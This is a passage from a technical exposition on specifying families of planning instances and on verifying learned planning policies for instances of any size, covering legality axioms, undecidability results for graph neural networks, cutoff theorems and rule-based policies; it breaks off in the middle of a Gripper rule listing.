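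More elaborate formulas do no better. For example, a tower of 2,000 blocks looks the same locally as a tower of 1,000 blocks next to a ring of 1,000. Each arrangement has one block on the table and one clear block, and the other 1,998 blocks each have exactly one block directly above and one directly below. Whether a formula with only a few nested quantifiers is true depends only on the surroundings of a few blocks, out to a limited distance. Each kind of surroundings occurs equally often in the two arrangements, so the formula is true of both or of neither. A formula with more quantifiers might distinguish these two arrangements, but it would fail to distinguish a similar pair with taller towers and a longer ring.

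The missing relation is the transitive closure of `on`, which holds between two blocks if one is anywhere above the other. The Spanner family has the same problem, because its links must not form a cycle of any length.

### Legality written as axioms

PDDL already has a feature that can define such relations. An axiom is a rule that derives new atoms from the atoms in a state. Grundke and colleagues (2024) propose adding axioms to a domain that derive one special atom, `legal()`, exactly when an initial state is permitted. For rings of blocks, four axioms are enough:

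```
above(u, v) ← on(u, v)
above(u, w) ← ∃v (on(u, v) ∧ above(v, w))
illegal()   ← ∃u above(u, u)
legal()     ← ¬illegal()
```

A program applies the first two axioms repeatedly until they yield nothing new. For the ring of A, B and C, it derives `above(A, B)`, `above(B, C)` and `above(C, A)` in the first pass. In the second it derives `above(A, C)`, `above(B, A)` and `above(C, B)`, and in the third that every block is above itself. The axiom for `illegal()` then rules the state out. The program evaluates the last axiom only after finishing the derivation of `illegal()`, since otherwise it might declare a state legal too early.

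Further axioms state that the hand is empty, that each block has at most one block directly on it and at most one directly under it, and that every block is either on the table or on another block.

Goals need a different treatment because they usually name objects, and the objects change from instance to instance. Grundke and colleagues give all instances of a domain one common goal and move the particulars into the initial state. In Logistics they add a predicate `at_g`, which records where each package should go. The common goal is then

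∀*p*, *l* (at_g(*p*, *l*) → at(*p*, *l*)),

which means that every package is wherever `at_g` says it should be. The axioms can now restrict goals as well, or combinations of initial state and goal. In the Transport domain, for instance, they can require that for each package some truck with free capacity can reach both its present location and its destination, which ensures that the instance is solvable.

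The axioms can also use an arbitrary ordering of the objects, which helps with conditions such as Spanner's requirement that there be at least as many spanners as nuts. Without an order, axioms cannot distinguish spanners at the same location, so they cannot count them. With an order, they can pair the first nut with the first spanner, the second with the second, and so on, and reject the instance if some nut has no partner. The result must be the same for every possible order. Grundke and colleagues show that axioms with an order can express every property of initial states that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, and that for a fixed domain these axioms can always be evaluated in polynomial time.

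In *Domain-Independent Instance Generation for Classical Planning*, Grundke, Helmert and Röger (2025) wrote legality axioms for nine of the ten domains in the competition's 2023 learning track, copying the constraints from the generators' code. The exception was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze. Its generator produces only solvable puzzles, and deciding solvability is PSPACE-complete, so there is almost certainly no polynomial-time test for it.

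### Checking competition instances

*Verifinsta* (Grundke, Röger and Helmert 2026) is a tool that uses existing planners to decide whether an instance belongs to a domain with legality axioms. It compares the instance's goal with the common goal, then turns the instance into a new planning problem with the same initial state, an added order on the objects, no actions, and `legal()` as the goal. Without actions, only the empty plan can solve this problem, and it does so exactly when the initial state is legal. Any planner that supports axioms can therefore do the check.

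They ran the tool on 1,688 instances from the 2023 learning track, with five minutes and 4 GB of memory for each:

| Domain | Legal | Illegal | Not decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack | 149 | 7 | 32 |
| Floortile | 169 | 1 | 17 |
| Rovers | 155 | 5 | 29 |
| Spanner | 142 | 0 | 37 |
| Five other domains | 945 | 0 | 0 |

All 13 illegal instances were very small, and people seem to have written them at least partly by hand. In the Floortile instance, where robots paint a floor, a tile counts as clear although a robot is standing on it. Four of the Rovers instances require an image or a soil or rock analysis that no rover has the equipment for.

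Most of the rejections in Childsnack initially came from a mistake in the specification. In this domain, a kitchen makes sandwiches for children, some of whom are allergic to gluten. The 2025 axioms required as many portions of bread as sandwiches, but the competition's generator creates as many portions as children. With these axioms, *Verifinsta* rejected 127 of the 188 instances. Grundke and colleagues corrected the axioms, and the table shows the result after the correction. Seven instances are still illegal, four of which had satisfied the old axioms. Grundke and colleagues also found smaller mistakes in the axioms of other domains, such as swapped parameters.

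The undecided instances are among the largest in their domains. In Spanner, the smallest undecided instance has 76 spanners, 42 nuts and 38 locations, and the largest instance in the set has more than 480 spanners. The test takes polynomial time in theory, but the planner first grounds the axioms and runs out of time or memory doing so. Raising the time limit to 30 minutes settled only eight more cases.

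### Generating the generators

Axioms can also be used to generate instances. The 2025 study translated them into a logic program and used a solver to find initial states that satisfy it. This worked for small instances, but in Blocksworld the solver began to run out of time at 27 blocks, while the competition uses up to 500. *NeSIG* (2023) trains two policies by reinforcement learning to build problems that are valid, diverse and hard to solve, but the training takes days.

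Müller and colleagues instead have a language model write the generator as an ordinary Python program. Their method, I2G, takes two kinds of constraints as input. Legality constraints hold for every instance of the domain, and the user writes them once as Python tests. One such constraint is that a truck can be in only one place. Subset constraints select the instances of interest, such as those in which all blocks start on the table. The user writes these as formulas in first-order logic extended with counting and transitive closure.

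I2G then puts the model's first program through rounds of testing and correction. In each round, it runs the program to generate 200 instances of ten different sizes, checks every instance against the constraints, and sends the model a report on the errors and on how varied the instances are. After ten minutes, I2G keeps the program that did best. It also checks each instance whenever someone uses the generator, and returns nothing if the check fails.

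Müller and colleagues made two generators for each of the ten learning-track domains, one with subset constraints and one without, for about four dollars in total. In the final tests, every instance from all 20 generators passed the checks. The researchers then tried to match the sizes of the competition's test instances in nine domains. The generators without subset constraints produced 268 of the 270 hard instances, which have 1,125 objects on average, in about an hour. The logic-program method had produced none of the hard instances and had taken 43 hours to produce fewer than half of the medium ones.

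An instance can pass the checks and still be unsolvable. I2G looks for unsolvable instances with a heuristic that ignores the facts an action makes false. Under this heuristic, a spanner stays usable after tightening a nut, so the heuristic treats one spanner as enough for any number of nuts. In Spanner, a legality constraint can rule out instances with too few spanners, but in Sokoban no quick test for unsolvable instances is available.

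The checks also do not show that a generator covers the whole family. The Floortile generator puts only one robot in each instance, although the domain allows several. All its instances are legal, but defining the family as the generator's output would exclude every instance in which two robots can block each other.

### Whether a family can be specified at all

Planning researchers disagree about how much of this work is worth doing. Geffner and Bonet argue that policies have to be learned from examples because no algorithm can derive them without a description of the intended states. They say that the family of instances is often infinite and not "representable", that the domain comes without such a description, and that first-order logic would not suffice to write one.

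Stein and colleagues, by contrast, argue that someone who wants a policy for many instances should have to say which ones, just as someone who wants a single plan has to supply an initial state and a goal. They treat the description of those instances as part of the problem and write it as validity constraints for the proof assistant Lean.

Whether Geffner and Bonet are right depends largely on what they mean by "representable", which they put in quotation marks themselves. They are right that first-order logic is too weak for Blocksworld. But nine sets of legality axioms show that stronger languages can describe most of the standard benchmark families, with Sokoban as a real exception. If they mean only that domains come without a description of their legal instances, they are right, and the problem is an old one. Müller and colleagues recall that Haslum and Scholz proposed a language for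 such constraints in 2003 and that the field never adopted it.

For benchmark domains, learning from examples doesn't avoid a specification, since the examples usually come from a generator whose code contains one. The argument for learning is stronger where instances come from real use. For example, a delivery company may have thousands of past orders but no rule that describes next year's orders.

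A proof always needs some description of the family of instances it covers. Bonet and Geffner show that a learned policy generalises correctly by analysing it by hand. One of their example policies clears a given block by repeatedly picking up a block from above it and putting that block down elsewhere. The policy never gets stuck, because the top block of a tower is always clear. This argument relies on there being no rings of blocks, whether or not anyone has stated that condition.

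### Valid proofs for the wrong family

A specification can include too many instances or too few. If it includes an unsolvable instance, no policy solves them all, so every attempt to prove a policy correct must fail, and someone will look for the cause. If it omits instances it should cover, a proof can still succeed, so the error is harder to notice.

The policy that stops collecting at ten spanners could be proved correct for all instances with at most ten nuts, but it would still fail on an instance with eleven. A proof based on the first Childsnack axioms would have applied to at most 61 of the competition's 188 instances. If two axioms contradict each other, no instance is legal, so every policy is vacuously safe.

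People can easily overlook part of a family, as a test by Müller and colleagues shows. In the Satellite domain, satellites turn towards targets and take images, and each can power only one instrument at a time. Müller and colleagues tested a GNN policy and a Python program written by a language model on instances with 10 to 100 objects. Both solved between 80% and 100% of the ordinary instances. When every satellite started with an instrument already switched on, the GNN still solved nearly all of them, but the program's success rate dropped sharply. The program had a bug that could make it fail if any instrument was on at the start, and the data used to develop it contained no instances in which every satellite began that way. Nobody had proved the program correct, but someone writing a specification with the same data in mind could easily have required all instruments to be off at the start,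 and a proof for that family would not have revealed the bug.

An explicit specification at least makes such gaps possible to find. Before attempting a proof, one can check whether known instances are legal, which is how the Childsnack error was found. Once the policy is in use, one can test each new instance before relying on the proof, provided the test and the proof use the same definition of the family. An instance that fails the test, or is too large for it, needs a separate check.

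## What can be decided for instances of any size

Even when an instance family is described exactly, verifying a policy on it can be undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case. This can happen for either of two reasons. A policy acts repeatedly, so a long run can carry out any computation. A GNN also accepts graphs of every size, so even a single decision has infinitely many possible inputs.

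### A planning domain that runs a Turing machine

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts.

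PDDL can describe such a machine. The objects are the cells, and the predicate `next` arranges them in a row. Other predicates record the symbol in each cell, the position of the head and the internal state. Each rule becomes an action schema. For the rule "in state A, on a 0, write a 1, move right and change to state B", the schema is:

```
(:action A-reads-0
  :parameters (?c ?d - cell)
  :precondition (and (head-A ?c) (zero ?c) (next ?c ?d))
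  :effect (and (not (head-A ?c)) (not (zero ?c))
               (one ?c) (head-B ?d)))
```

A rule that halts the machine makes the atom `halted` true, and `halted` is the unsafety condition. The family consists of all rows of cells, of any length, with a 0 in every cell, the machine in state A, and its head on any cell.

At most one action is applicable in each state, so the policy takes it. If the machine halts, it uses only finitely many cells, so the policy reaches `halted` on any row with enough room around the head. If the machine never halts, the head either gets stuck at an end of the row or moves in a loop, and `halted` stays false on every row. The family therefore contains an unsafe instance exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could verify every policy on every family would solve the halting problem.

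A machine with two internal states and four rules shows how the size of the instance matters:

| State | Symbol read | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | write 1, move right, change to B |
| A | 1 | write 1, move left, change to B |
| B | 0 | write 1, move left, change to A |
| B | 1 | halt |

This machine halts at its sixth step, but only if there are two cells to the left of the starting cell and one to the right, so the domain is safe on every row of up to three cells and unsafe on a row of four with the head on the third. Larger machines can need far more room. The five-state machine with the longest halting run takes 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 ones on the tape. Its domain has only ten action schemas but is safe on every row with fewer than 4,098 cells. No formula can predict from the domain file how large the first unsafe instance might be, because such a formula would again solve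 the halting problem.

Safety is still decidable on a single finite instance. With four cells, the two-state machine has 2 × 4 × 2⁴ = 128 configurations, so after 128 steps it must have halted, got stuck or repeated a configuration. A program that checks the instances in order of size will therefore eventually find an unsafe one if any exists. No program can confirm every safe family, because running it alongside the first program and waiting for either to finish would decide the halting problem.

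Because the theorem covers all domains and policies together, it does not rule out a proof for a particular policy in Spanner or Blocksworld. But a general verification tool must either sometimes fail to answer or accept only a restricted class of problems. Using simpler networks would not remove this limit, since the policy in this example never has more than one action to choose from.

### One decision on graphs of any size

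The opposite case is a policy that makes one decision and then stops. In Spanner, one might ask whether there is any state, with any number of objects, in which the network scores walking on higher than picking up a spanner that bob still needs. A solver can answer such questions for a network with a fixed number of inputs, and policy predicate abstraction relies on this.

*Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every GNN that classifies whole graphs, whether there is a graph for which it outputs 0. In each round of these GNNs, every node adds up its neighbours' vectors, and a small ReLU network combines the sum with the node's own vector. After the last round, the GNN sums the vectors of all nodes and passes the total through another ReLU network.

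The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable puzzle about tiles. Each tile has an upper and a lower word, and the task is to find a sequence of tiles, with repetitions allowed, whose upper words spell the same text as their lower words. One example has three tiles:

| Tile | Upper word | Lower word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aab | aa |
| 2 | b | abb |
| 3 | ba | bb |

The sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 is a solution, since both rows then spell *aabbaaabb*. Sälzer and Lange turn any such puzzle into a network in three steps:

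1. They represent a solution as a graph. One chain of nodes spells the upper text, with one letter per node, and another chain spells the lower text. Edges between the chains mark where each tile begins, and auxiliary nodes make it possible to check that both texts use the same tiles in the same order.
2. They express the correctness of the solution as linear inequalities. Most of these concern the numbers at one node and the sums of those numbers over its neighbours. A graph that satisfies all the inequalities exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.
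3. They build the inequalities into a network. For the inequality *x* ≤ *m*, the network computes ReLU(ReLU(*x* − *m*) − ReLU(*x* − (*m* + 1))), which is 0 if the inequality holds and positive if it does not. None of these terms can be negative, so their sum over all nodes is 0 only if every node satisfies every inequality.

The network therefore outputs 0 on some graph exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and no algorithm can decide for every puzzle whether it has one. With a small change to the network, the proof also covers comparisons between two outputs, such as those needed when a policy chooses the action with the higher score.

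Sälzer and Lange also showed that verification is decidable when the GNN classifies a single node, without summing over the whole graph, and no node has more than *d* neighbours. After *k* rounds, the output depends only on nodes at most *k* steps away, and unfolding these nodes into a tree of depth *k* doesn't change it. There are finitely many such trees, and on each one the GNN is equivalent to an ordinary network with a fixed number of inputs, so the problem is decidable. Checking them all is hardly practical, though. With three neighbours per node and the 30 rounds used in the GNN of Ståhlberg and colleagues, the largest tree has about 3.2 billion nodes.

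Planning domains often violate the limit on neighbours as well. In Spanner, the gate shares an `at` atom with every nut, although in Blocksworld a block has at most one block directly above it and one directly below. Sälzer and Lange note that even classifying a single node becomes undecidable if one may require the input to contain a node connected to all others.

### How the answer depends on the network

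In the proof of Sälzer and Lange, nodes can carry arbitrary real numbers, while a PDDL state contains only true-or-false facts. Restricting the initial values to 0 and 1 makes some cases decidable. Schwarzentruber (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*, gives an overview of such cases, based largely on work by Benedikt and colleagues. The answer depends on three things:

- The activation function may be ReLU or truncated ReLU, which also cuts off values above 1.
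- The edges may be directed, so that a node receives messages only from the nodes its edges point to, or undirected, so that messages travel both ways.
- The network may have a global readout, which gives every node the sum over all nodes in the graph.

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a network accepts any node in any graph:

| Network | Directed graphs | Undirected graphs |
|---|---|---|
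| Truncated ReLU, no readout | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ReLU, no readout | NEXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Truncated ReLU, global readout | NEXPTIME-complete (for integer weights) | undecidable |
| ReLU, global readout | undecidable | undecidable |

A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with polynomial memory, but all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. A NEXPTIME-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. The ReLU case on directed graphs becomes NP-complete if the number of layers has a fixed limit.

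Verification is easier with truncated ReLU because it keeps every number between 0 and 1. If the weights are integers, each number is either 0 or 1, so a node has finitely many possible vectors. With ordinary ReLU, a node can store a count of any size. Undirected edges make verification harder still, because a node connected to all the others can add up their numbers and send the total back to each one, which has the same effect as a global readout.

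The proof for truncated ReLU with a readout on undirected graphs uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a set of polynomial equations has a solution in whole numbers. This problem is undecidable even if every equation has the form *x* = 1, *x* = *y* + *z* or *x* = *y* × *z*. Schwarzentruber represents the value of each variable by the size of a group of nodes, so 6 = 2 × 3 becomes groups of six, two and three nodes. Each node in the group of two must have as many neighbours in the group of six as there are nodes in the group of three, and each node in the group of six must have exactly one neighbour in the group of two. The group of six must therefore have 2 × 3 nodes. The readout provides the size of the group of three, and because the graph is undirected, both conditions apply to the same edges.

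The GNN of Ståhlberg and colleagues most resembles the undecidable cases, because its messages travel both ways and it sums over all objects at the end. But it aggregates over neighbours with a smooth maximum instead of a sum, so none of these theorems covers it exactly.

### Networks with limited precision

Real networks store each value in a fixed number of bits. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) shows that this makes the problem decidable for networks without a global readout, and that it is in PSPACE for any reasonable activation function. One example in the paper is a graph neural network that detects bots on a social network. A typical property to verify is that it flags every account that sends at least 100 messages per minute, whatever the rest of the social network looks like.

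With a global readout, the problem is still decidable but harder. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether some graph has a given property is NEXPTIME-complete, and deciding whether all graphs have it is coNEXPTIME-complete. The paper's algorithm sorts nodes into types by the values of all intermediate results at each node. There are finitely many types because each result has finitely many possible values, so the algorithm only has to determine how many nodes of each type a graph would need. The proof assumes that repeated addition gives the same result as multiplication, which is true in some fixed-point arithmetics but not in floating-point arithmetic, which GNNs usually use.

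The problem becomes easier if the search is limited to graphs with at most *N* vertices. Finding a counterexample is then NP-complete, and proving that there is none is coNP-complete. Chernobrovkin and colleagues tested this in practice by translating networks into C programs and running an existing program verifier on them. For a trained network with one layer and two numbers per node, the verifier took 16.8 seconds for graphs with one vertex and 5,421 seconds for graphs with two. Another small network scaled better, taking 0.09 seconds for one vertex and 33 seconds for six, although there are about 69 billion directed graphs on six vertices. Both networks are far smaller than the GNN of Ståhlberg and colleagues, and even the small Spanner example has nine objects.

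The results from Sälzer and Lange onwards all concern a single decision rather than a run of the policy, so even a proof that the network never makes a certain choice would not show that the policy is safe.

### What a GNN can and cannot distinguish

The undecidability proofs rely on GNNs' ability to count. But GNNs cannot detect some simple differences between states, and colour refinement shows which ones. Each object starts with a colour that represents its own facts. In each round, it gets a new colour based on its old one and on how many neighbours it has of each colour. If two objects have the same colour after *t* rounds, every GNN gives them the same vector after *t* layers, whatever its weights.

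Colour refinement distinguishes two graphs exactly when some formula of the logic C2 is true of one and false of the other. C2 is first-order logic with only two variables and with quantifiers such as "there are at least three", so it can express, for example, that a location has at least three spanners.

Two states in Logistics show what this excludes. Both have two packages, two trucks and two locations, and each truck carries one package. In one state, each truck is at its package's destination, so unloading both packages reaches the goal in two actions. In the other, each truck is at the destination of the other truck's package, so both trucks have to drive before unloading, and reaching the goal takes four actions.

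In both states, each package is in one truck and has one destination, each truck carries one package and is at one location, and each location has one truck and is the destination of one package. Colour refinement therefore gives all packages the same colour in both states, and does the same for trucks and for locations. A GNN that reads only these facts computes the same *V*(*s*) for both states, so its estimate of the distance to the goal is wrong for at least one of them. Describing the difference takes three variables, one each for the package, its truck and the location. The policy may still act correctly, because it compares successor states, which can differ in colour.

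In the other direction, Chernobrovkin and colleagues report a result by Barceló and colleagues that GNNs with a global readout can compute any node property that C2 can express. Some can also compute properties that no first-order formula can express, such as whether a graph has more than twice as many animals as humans. In Spanner, a GNN could subtract the number of usable spanners from the number of loose nuts. This is consistent with the limits of colour refinement because, for any two particular graphs with different totals, some C2 formula distinguishes them, although no single formula compares the totals in all graphs.

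This extra ability is a drawback for verification. An algorithm can decide whether any finite graph satisfies a given C2 formula. If each choice of a policy corresponded to a C2 formula, questions about single decisions would therefore be decidable for properties that are also in C2. This guarantee does not extend to GNNs that compare unbounded totals.

### Cutoffs for systems of identical agents

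Some restricted classes of systems have a cutoff, an instance size such that a property that holds for all instances up to that size holds for instances of every size. If the cutoff is known, verifying an infinite family only requires verifying the finitely many instances up to that size.

*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) proves a cutoff theorem for systems with any number of identical agents. Each agent has the same finite set of local states, and what it may do depends only on its own local state. In each step, either one agent acts alone or all agents perform the same action together. The theorem covers properties of the form "for any *k* different agents, ...", which can refer to all future paths and to what an agent knows. The cutoff for such a property is *k*, so only the system with *k* agents needs to be checked.

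Their example has robots moving forward on separate tracks. A robot's sensor may be off by one position, and the robot halts when the reading is at least 3. The robot must not halt before position 2, and it must not leave the region from 2 to 4 once it has entered. Both requirements concern one robot at a time, so the cutoff is 1. Another property is that a halted robot knows every other robot is within the region. This property concerns pairs of robots and has a cutoff of 2. A program by Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked it on two robots in less than 0.1 seconds, which proves it for any number. Without the theorem, an ordinary verification tool could not even build the model for 90 robots within an hour.

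Because all agents are identical, what holds for the first *k* agents holds for any other *k* agents. It is then enough to prove that the first *k* can behave in the same ways whether or not there are others. Deleting the others from a run leaves a valid run of *k* agents. Conversely, agents can be added to a run if each copies the first agent, since none of them then blocks an action that all agents perform together.

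Kouvaros and Lomuscio point out that verification for any number of agents is undecidable in general, and that their method achieves small cutoffs by covering fewer systems. They also have to exclude properties about the next step, because such properties can be used to count the agents. The theorem does not cover most planning domains. In Spanner, for example, tightening a nut involves a man, a spanner and a nut, so it is neither the action of a single agent nor one that all agents perform together. A spanner can also be at any of an unlimited number of locations, so it has infinitely many local states across the whole family.

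### Searching backwards from the unsafe states

Another method needs no cutoff. It starts from a formula for the unsafe states and uses an SMT solver to find the states that can reach them in one step, then the states one step before those, and so on. If the search stops finding new states without having reached an initial state, the system is safe.

Suppose any number of trucks have to cross a one-lane bridge. A truck may enter only when the bridge is empty, and a state is unsafe if two or more trucks are on the bridge. A truck that enters cannot cause an unsafe state, because it will be the only one on the bridge. A truck that leaves can result in an unsafe state only if at least three trucks were on the bridge, which was already unsafe. The search therefore ends after one round. If the bridge is empty at the start, no unsafe state can be reached, however many trucks there are.

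One search covers every number of trucks because the formula "two different trucks are on the bridge" mentions only two trucks. In other systems, each round of the search may add new states and the search may never end, as the Turing machine example implies. If a learned policy decides when trucks enter, the solver also needs a formula for the policy's choices. For a GNN that sums over all trucks, this again raises the questions that Sälzer and Lange showed to be undecidable.

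### Small counterexamples for single steps

Planning domains can have cutoffs for single steps even when they have none for whole runs. Single-step cutoffs are useful for checking invariants, which are properties that hold initially and that every step preserves. If an invariant rules out all unsafe states, no run can reach one, so it is enough to examine one step at a time.

A rule-based policy for Spanner might let bob leave a location only when no spanner is lying there. A suitable invariant is that no spanner lies at any location behind him. It holds initially because bob starts at the shed, which has no locations behind it. Only walking could violate it, since the other actions neither move bob nor put a spanner down.

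Suppose that walking violates the invariant in an instance with a million objects, so that after the step a spanner is at some location behind bob. We can delete everything except bob, that spanner, its location and the two locations between which he walked. If the state records which locations are behind which, the invariant still holds before the step in this small state. Bob may still walk, because deleting objects cannot put a spanner in front of him, and the step still violates the invariant. So any violation in an instance of any size would also appear in a state with at most five objects.

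No such small state exists. Each location behind bob after he moves was either already behind him, and so had no spanners, or is the one he just left, which the policy lets him leave only when no spanners remain there. The invariant therefore holds in every instance. If there are at least as many spanners as nuts, bob can always collect enough of them, so the policy is safe on the whole family.

The argument works because the policy's condition still holds after other objects are deleted. A condition that some object exists would also work, since one could keep that object. But if the policy depends on the total number of objects, its action may change after the deletion.

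### Why GNN policies have no common cutoff

A GNN's output can depend on the total number of objects. For example, if each object contributes 1 to the final sum, the sum is the number of objects *n*, and the output layer can compute ReLU(*n* − *N*) for a fixed *N*. The result is 0 for instances with up to *N* objects and positive for larger ones. The networks that Sälzer and Lange studied can compute this function.

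This becomes a Spanner policy if `walk` scores 2 × ReLU(*n* − *N*) and the other two actions each score 1. The policy takes the applicable action with the highest score. The family consists of all instances with as many spanners as nuts, at least one of each, and all spanners on the path before the gate.

- With at most *N* objects, `walk` scores 0, so bob picks up every spanner at a location before he moves on. He reaches the gate with enough spanners and tightens all the nuts.
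- With more than *N* objects, `walk` scores at least 2, so bob walks past every spanner and arrives at the gate with none.

For any proposed cutoff *c*, the policy with *N* = *c* is safe on all instances with up to *c* objects and unsafe on all larger ones. No number can therefore serve as a cutoff for all GNN policies. This is true even if the policies all have the same architecture, because changing *N* changes only one weight.

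Every policy trivially has a cutoff. If it fails on some instance, the size of that instance is a cutoff, and if it never fails, any size is a cutoff. But by the Turing machine argument, no algorithm can find a cutoff for every domain and policy.

Limited precision bounds *N*, but the bound is too large to be useful. If a program repeatedly adds 1 to a sum in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sum stops growing at 16,777,216. Precision alone would therefore give this kind of network a cutoff of nearly 17 million objects, about 20,000 times as many as in the largest Spanner instance that Aichmüller and colleagues tested.

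## Proofs about policies learned as symbolic rules

If a neural network's behaviour changes above *N* objects, the change is hard to detect because nobody can determine *N* by inspecting the weights. Some researchers therefore learn policies as short lists of rules about properties that people understand, such as the number of blocks above block A. In *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021) learned such rules for nine planning problems, from at most three small instances each. They argued by hand that the rules work on instances of any size.

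### Features and rules

A rule for a whole domain cannot name objects, so it refers to features. A feature assigns each state a truth value or a non-negative integer. Its definition uses only the domain's predicates, so the feature has a value in every state of every instance.

A program generates the features from a grammar based on description logic, a family of logics for describing sets of objects. The grammar builds concepts, which stand for sets of objects, and roles, which stand for sets of pairs. Predicates with one argument are the simplest concepts, and predicates with two arguments are the simplest roles. From a concept *C* and a role *R* the grammar builds further expressions, including:

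- ¬*C*, the objects that are not in *C*
- ∃*R*.*C*, the objects that *R* relates to at least one object in *C*
- ∀*R*.*C*, the objects that *R* relates only to objects in *C*
- *R*⁺, the transitive closure of *R*

In Blocksworld, ∃on⁺.{A} is the set of blocks anywhere above A. The grammar can also refer to the goal, using a second copy of each predicate, which is true only of the atoms in the goal. For instance, the role `on_g` relates each block to the block it must end up on, wherever it is now.

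A numerical feature counts the objects in a concept or measures the distance between two concepts in steps along a role. A count that never exceeds 1 in the training instances becomes a Boolean feature. The complexity of a feature is the size of the expression that defines it, and the program generates all features up to a chosen complexity.

A rule *C* ↦ *E* consists of conditions *C* and effects *E*. The conditions require Boolean features to be true or false and numerical features to be zero or positive. The effects describe how features change in a transition. For a numerical feature *n*, *n*↓ means that *n* decreases, *n*↑ that it increases, and *n*? that it may change in any way or stay the same. A feature that does not appear in the effects must keep its value. The policy allows every transition that satisfies at least one rule, whichever action causes it.

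This language cannot express the policy that stops collecting at ten spanners. Its conditions compare numbers only with zero, and the grammar has no expression for "at least ten spanners".

### A proof for grids of any size

In one of the nine problems, an agent has to collect all the rewards scattered over a grid in which some cells are blocked. Let *r* be the number of rewards left and *d* the distance from the agent to the nearest one, along free cells. Geffner and Bonet give this policy:

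```
{r > 0, d > 0} ↦ {d↓}         move closer to the nearest reward
{r > 0, d = 0} ↦ {r↓, d?}     pick up the reward
```

Suppose the grid is a row of six cells, with the agent in the first and rewards in the third and sixth. The pair (*r*, *d*) starts at (2, 2). Two moves take it to (2, 1) and then (2, 0), and the first pickup takes it to (1, 3). After three more moves it is (1, 0), and the second pickup reaches the goal.

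The policy is correct on every grid where the agent can reach all the rewards, whatever the size of the grid or the number of rewards. It is safe because the agent can always walk back, so there are no dead ends. It is closed because the agent can pick up a reward if it is standing on one and can otherwise take the first step of a shortest path to the nearest one. To show that it is acyclic, we compare the pairs (*r*, *d*) by *r* first, and by *d* if *r* is equal. Every allowed step makes the pair smaller in this order, and a pair of non-negative whole numbers cannot keep getting smaller forever.

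The version that Francès and colleagues learned from a single 5 × 5 grid differs only in requiring *d* to increase after a pickup. A pickup always increases *d*, because a cell has at most one reward and *d* exceeds the number of objects when no rewards are left.

### Learning from one to three instances

The learning program first lists every reachable state and transition of the training instances. It then passes a large logical formula to a Max-SAT solver, which looks for the cheapest way to satisfy it. The solver decides which features to select and which transitions to mark as good, subject to these constraints:

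1. Every alive state has at least one good transition.
2. No good transition leads to a dead end.
3. Each alive state gets a number that is at least its distance to the goal and at most twice that distance, and every good transition leads to a smaller number.
4. For any goal state and any other state, some selected feature distinguishes them.
5. If one transition is good and another is not, some selected feature changes differently in the two.

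The first three constraints make the policy closed, safe and acyclic on the training instances. The last one ensures that rules can express the choice of transitions. The solver picks a solution with the lowest total feature complexity.

Francès and colleagues prove that the formula has a solution exactly when some policy over the available features solves the training instances from every alive state and distinguishes goals from other states. The theorem does not extend to other instances. The policy is expected to work on those because simple features are less likely to overfit the training data.

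One training instance was enough for five of the nine problems. Three needed two instances, and Spanner needed three. The pools contained between 188 and 1,896 features, and the final policies had one to seven rules. Learning took two seconds for the reward problem and about 51 minutes for Delivery, in which a truck collects packages on a grid. The formula for Delivery had 38.2 million clauses, although the largest training grid was 4 × 4. The method cannot handle much larger training instances because it has to list the whole state space.

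### Proofs written by hand

Francès and colleagues prove most of their policies correct the same way as the reward policy. They show that each alive state has an allowed transition and then look for a list of numbers that every allowed transition makes smaller. The numbers need not be features that the policy uses. For a policy that moves misplaced blocks to the table and then builds the target towers from the bottom up, the list contains the number of blocks not yet well placed and the number of blocks not on the table.

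This is enough only if the domain has no dead ends. Of the nine problems, only Spanner has them, and the paper offers only what it calls an intuition for why the learned policy is safe there. The policy uses three features: the number *n* of loose nuts, the number *h* of objects that the man is not holding, and whether his location is empty of spanners and nuts (*e*).

```
{n > 0, h > 0, e}  ↦ {e?}
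{n > 0, h > 0, ¬e} ↦ {h↓, e?}  or  {n↓}
```

The first rule lets the man walk on from an empty location. At any other location he has to pick up a spanner or tighten a nut, so he never leaves a spanner behind. The safety proof from the previous section therefore applies to this learned policy too.

The paper's argument also has a small gap. Its list contains the number of spanners left behind, the number of loose nuts and the distance to the gate, none of which changes when the man picks up a spanner. Adding *h* to the end of the list closes the gap, because *h* falls with every pickup. The policy itself is correct, but such errors are easy to make and overlook in a hand proof.

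### Termination on every instance at once

A program can do part of the proof by checking whether the policy is structurally terminating, which means that the way its rules change the features makes an infinite run impossible, whatever the features mean. In the reward policy, no rule increases *r*, so *r* can change only a finite number of times. After its last change, only the first rule can apply, and it always decreases *d*, so the run must end.

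Bonet and Geffner turn this reasoning into a general test. A feature is monotone if no rule can increase it or if no rule can decrease it. Within one instance, every feature has a smallest and a largest value, so a monotone feature changes only finitely often. A feature *f* is monotone given another feature *g* if it is monotone among the rules that can leave *g* unchanged. The test handles the rules that can apply when *g* = 0 separately from those that can apply when *g* > 0.

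A policy is stratified if every rule changes some feature and the features can be ranked so that those of rank 0 are monotone and every other feature is monotone given some feature of lower rank. Gripper, in which a robot carries balls from room A to room B, shows why the two cases for *g* matter. Let *n* be the number of balls in room A and *m* the number that the robot holds, and let *A* be true when the robot is in room A.

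```
{n > 0}       ↦ {n↓, m?}      pick up a ball in room A
{m > 0}       ↦ {m↓}          drop a ball in room B
{A, m > 0}    ↦ {¬A}          go to room B
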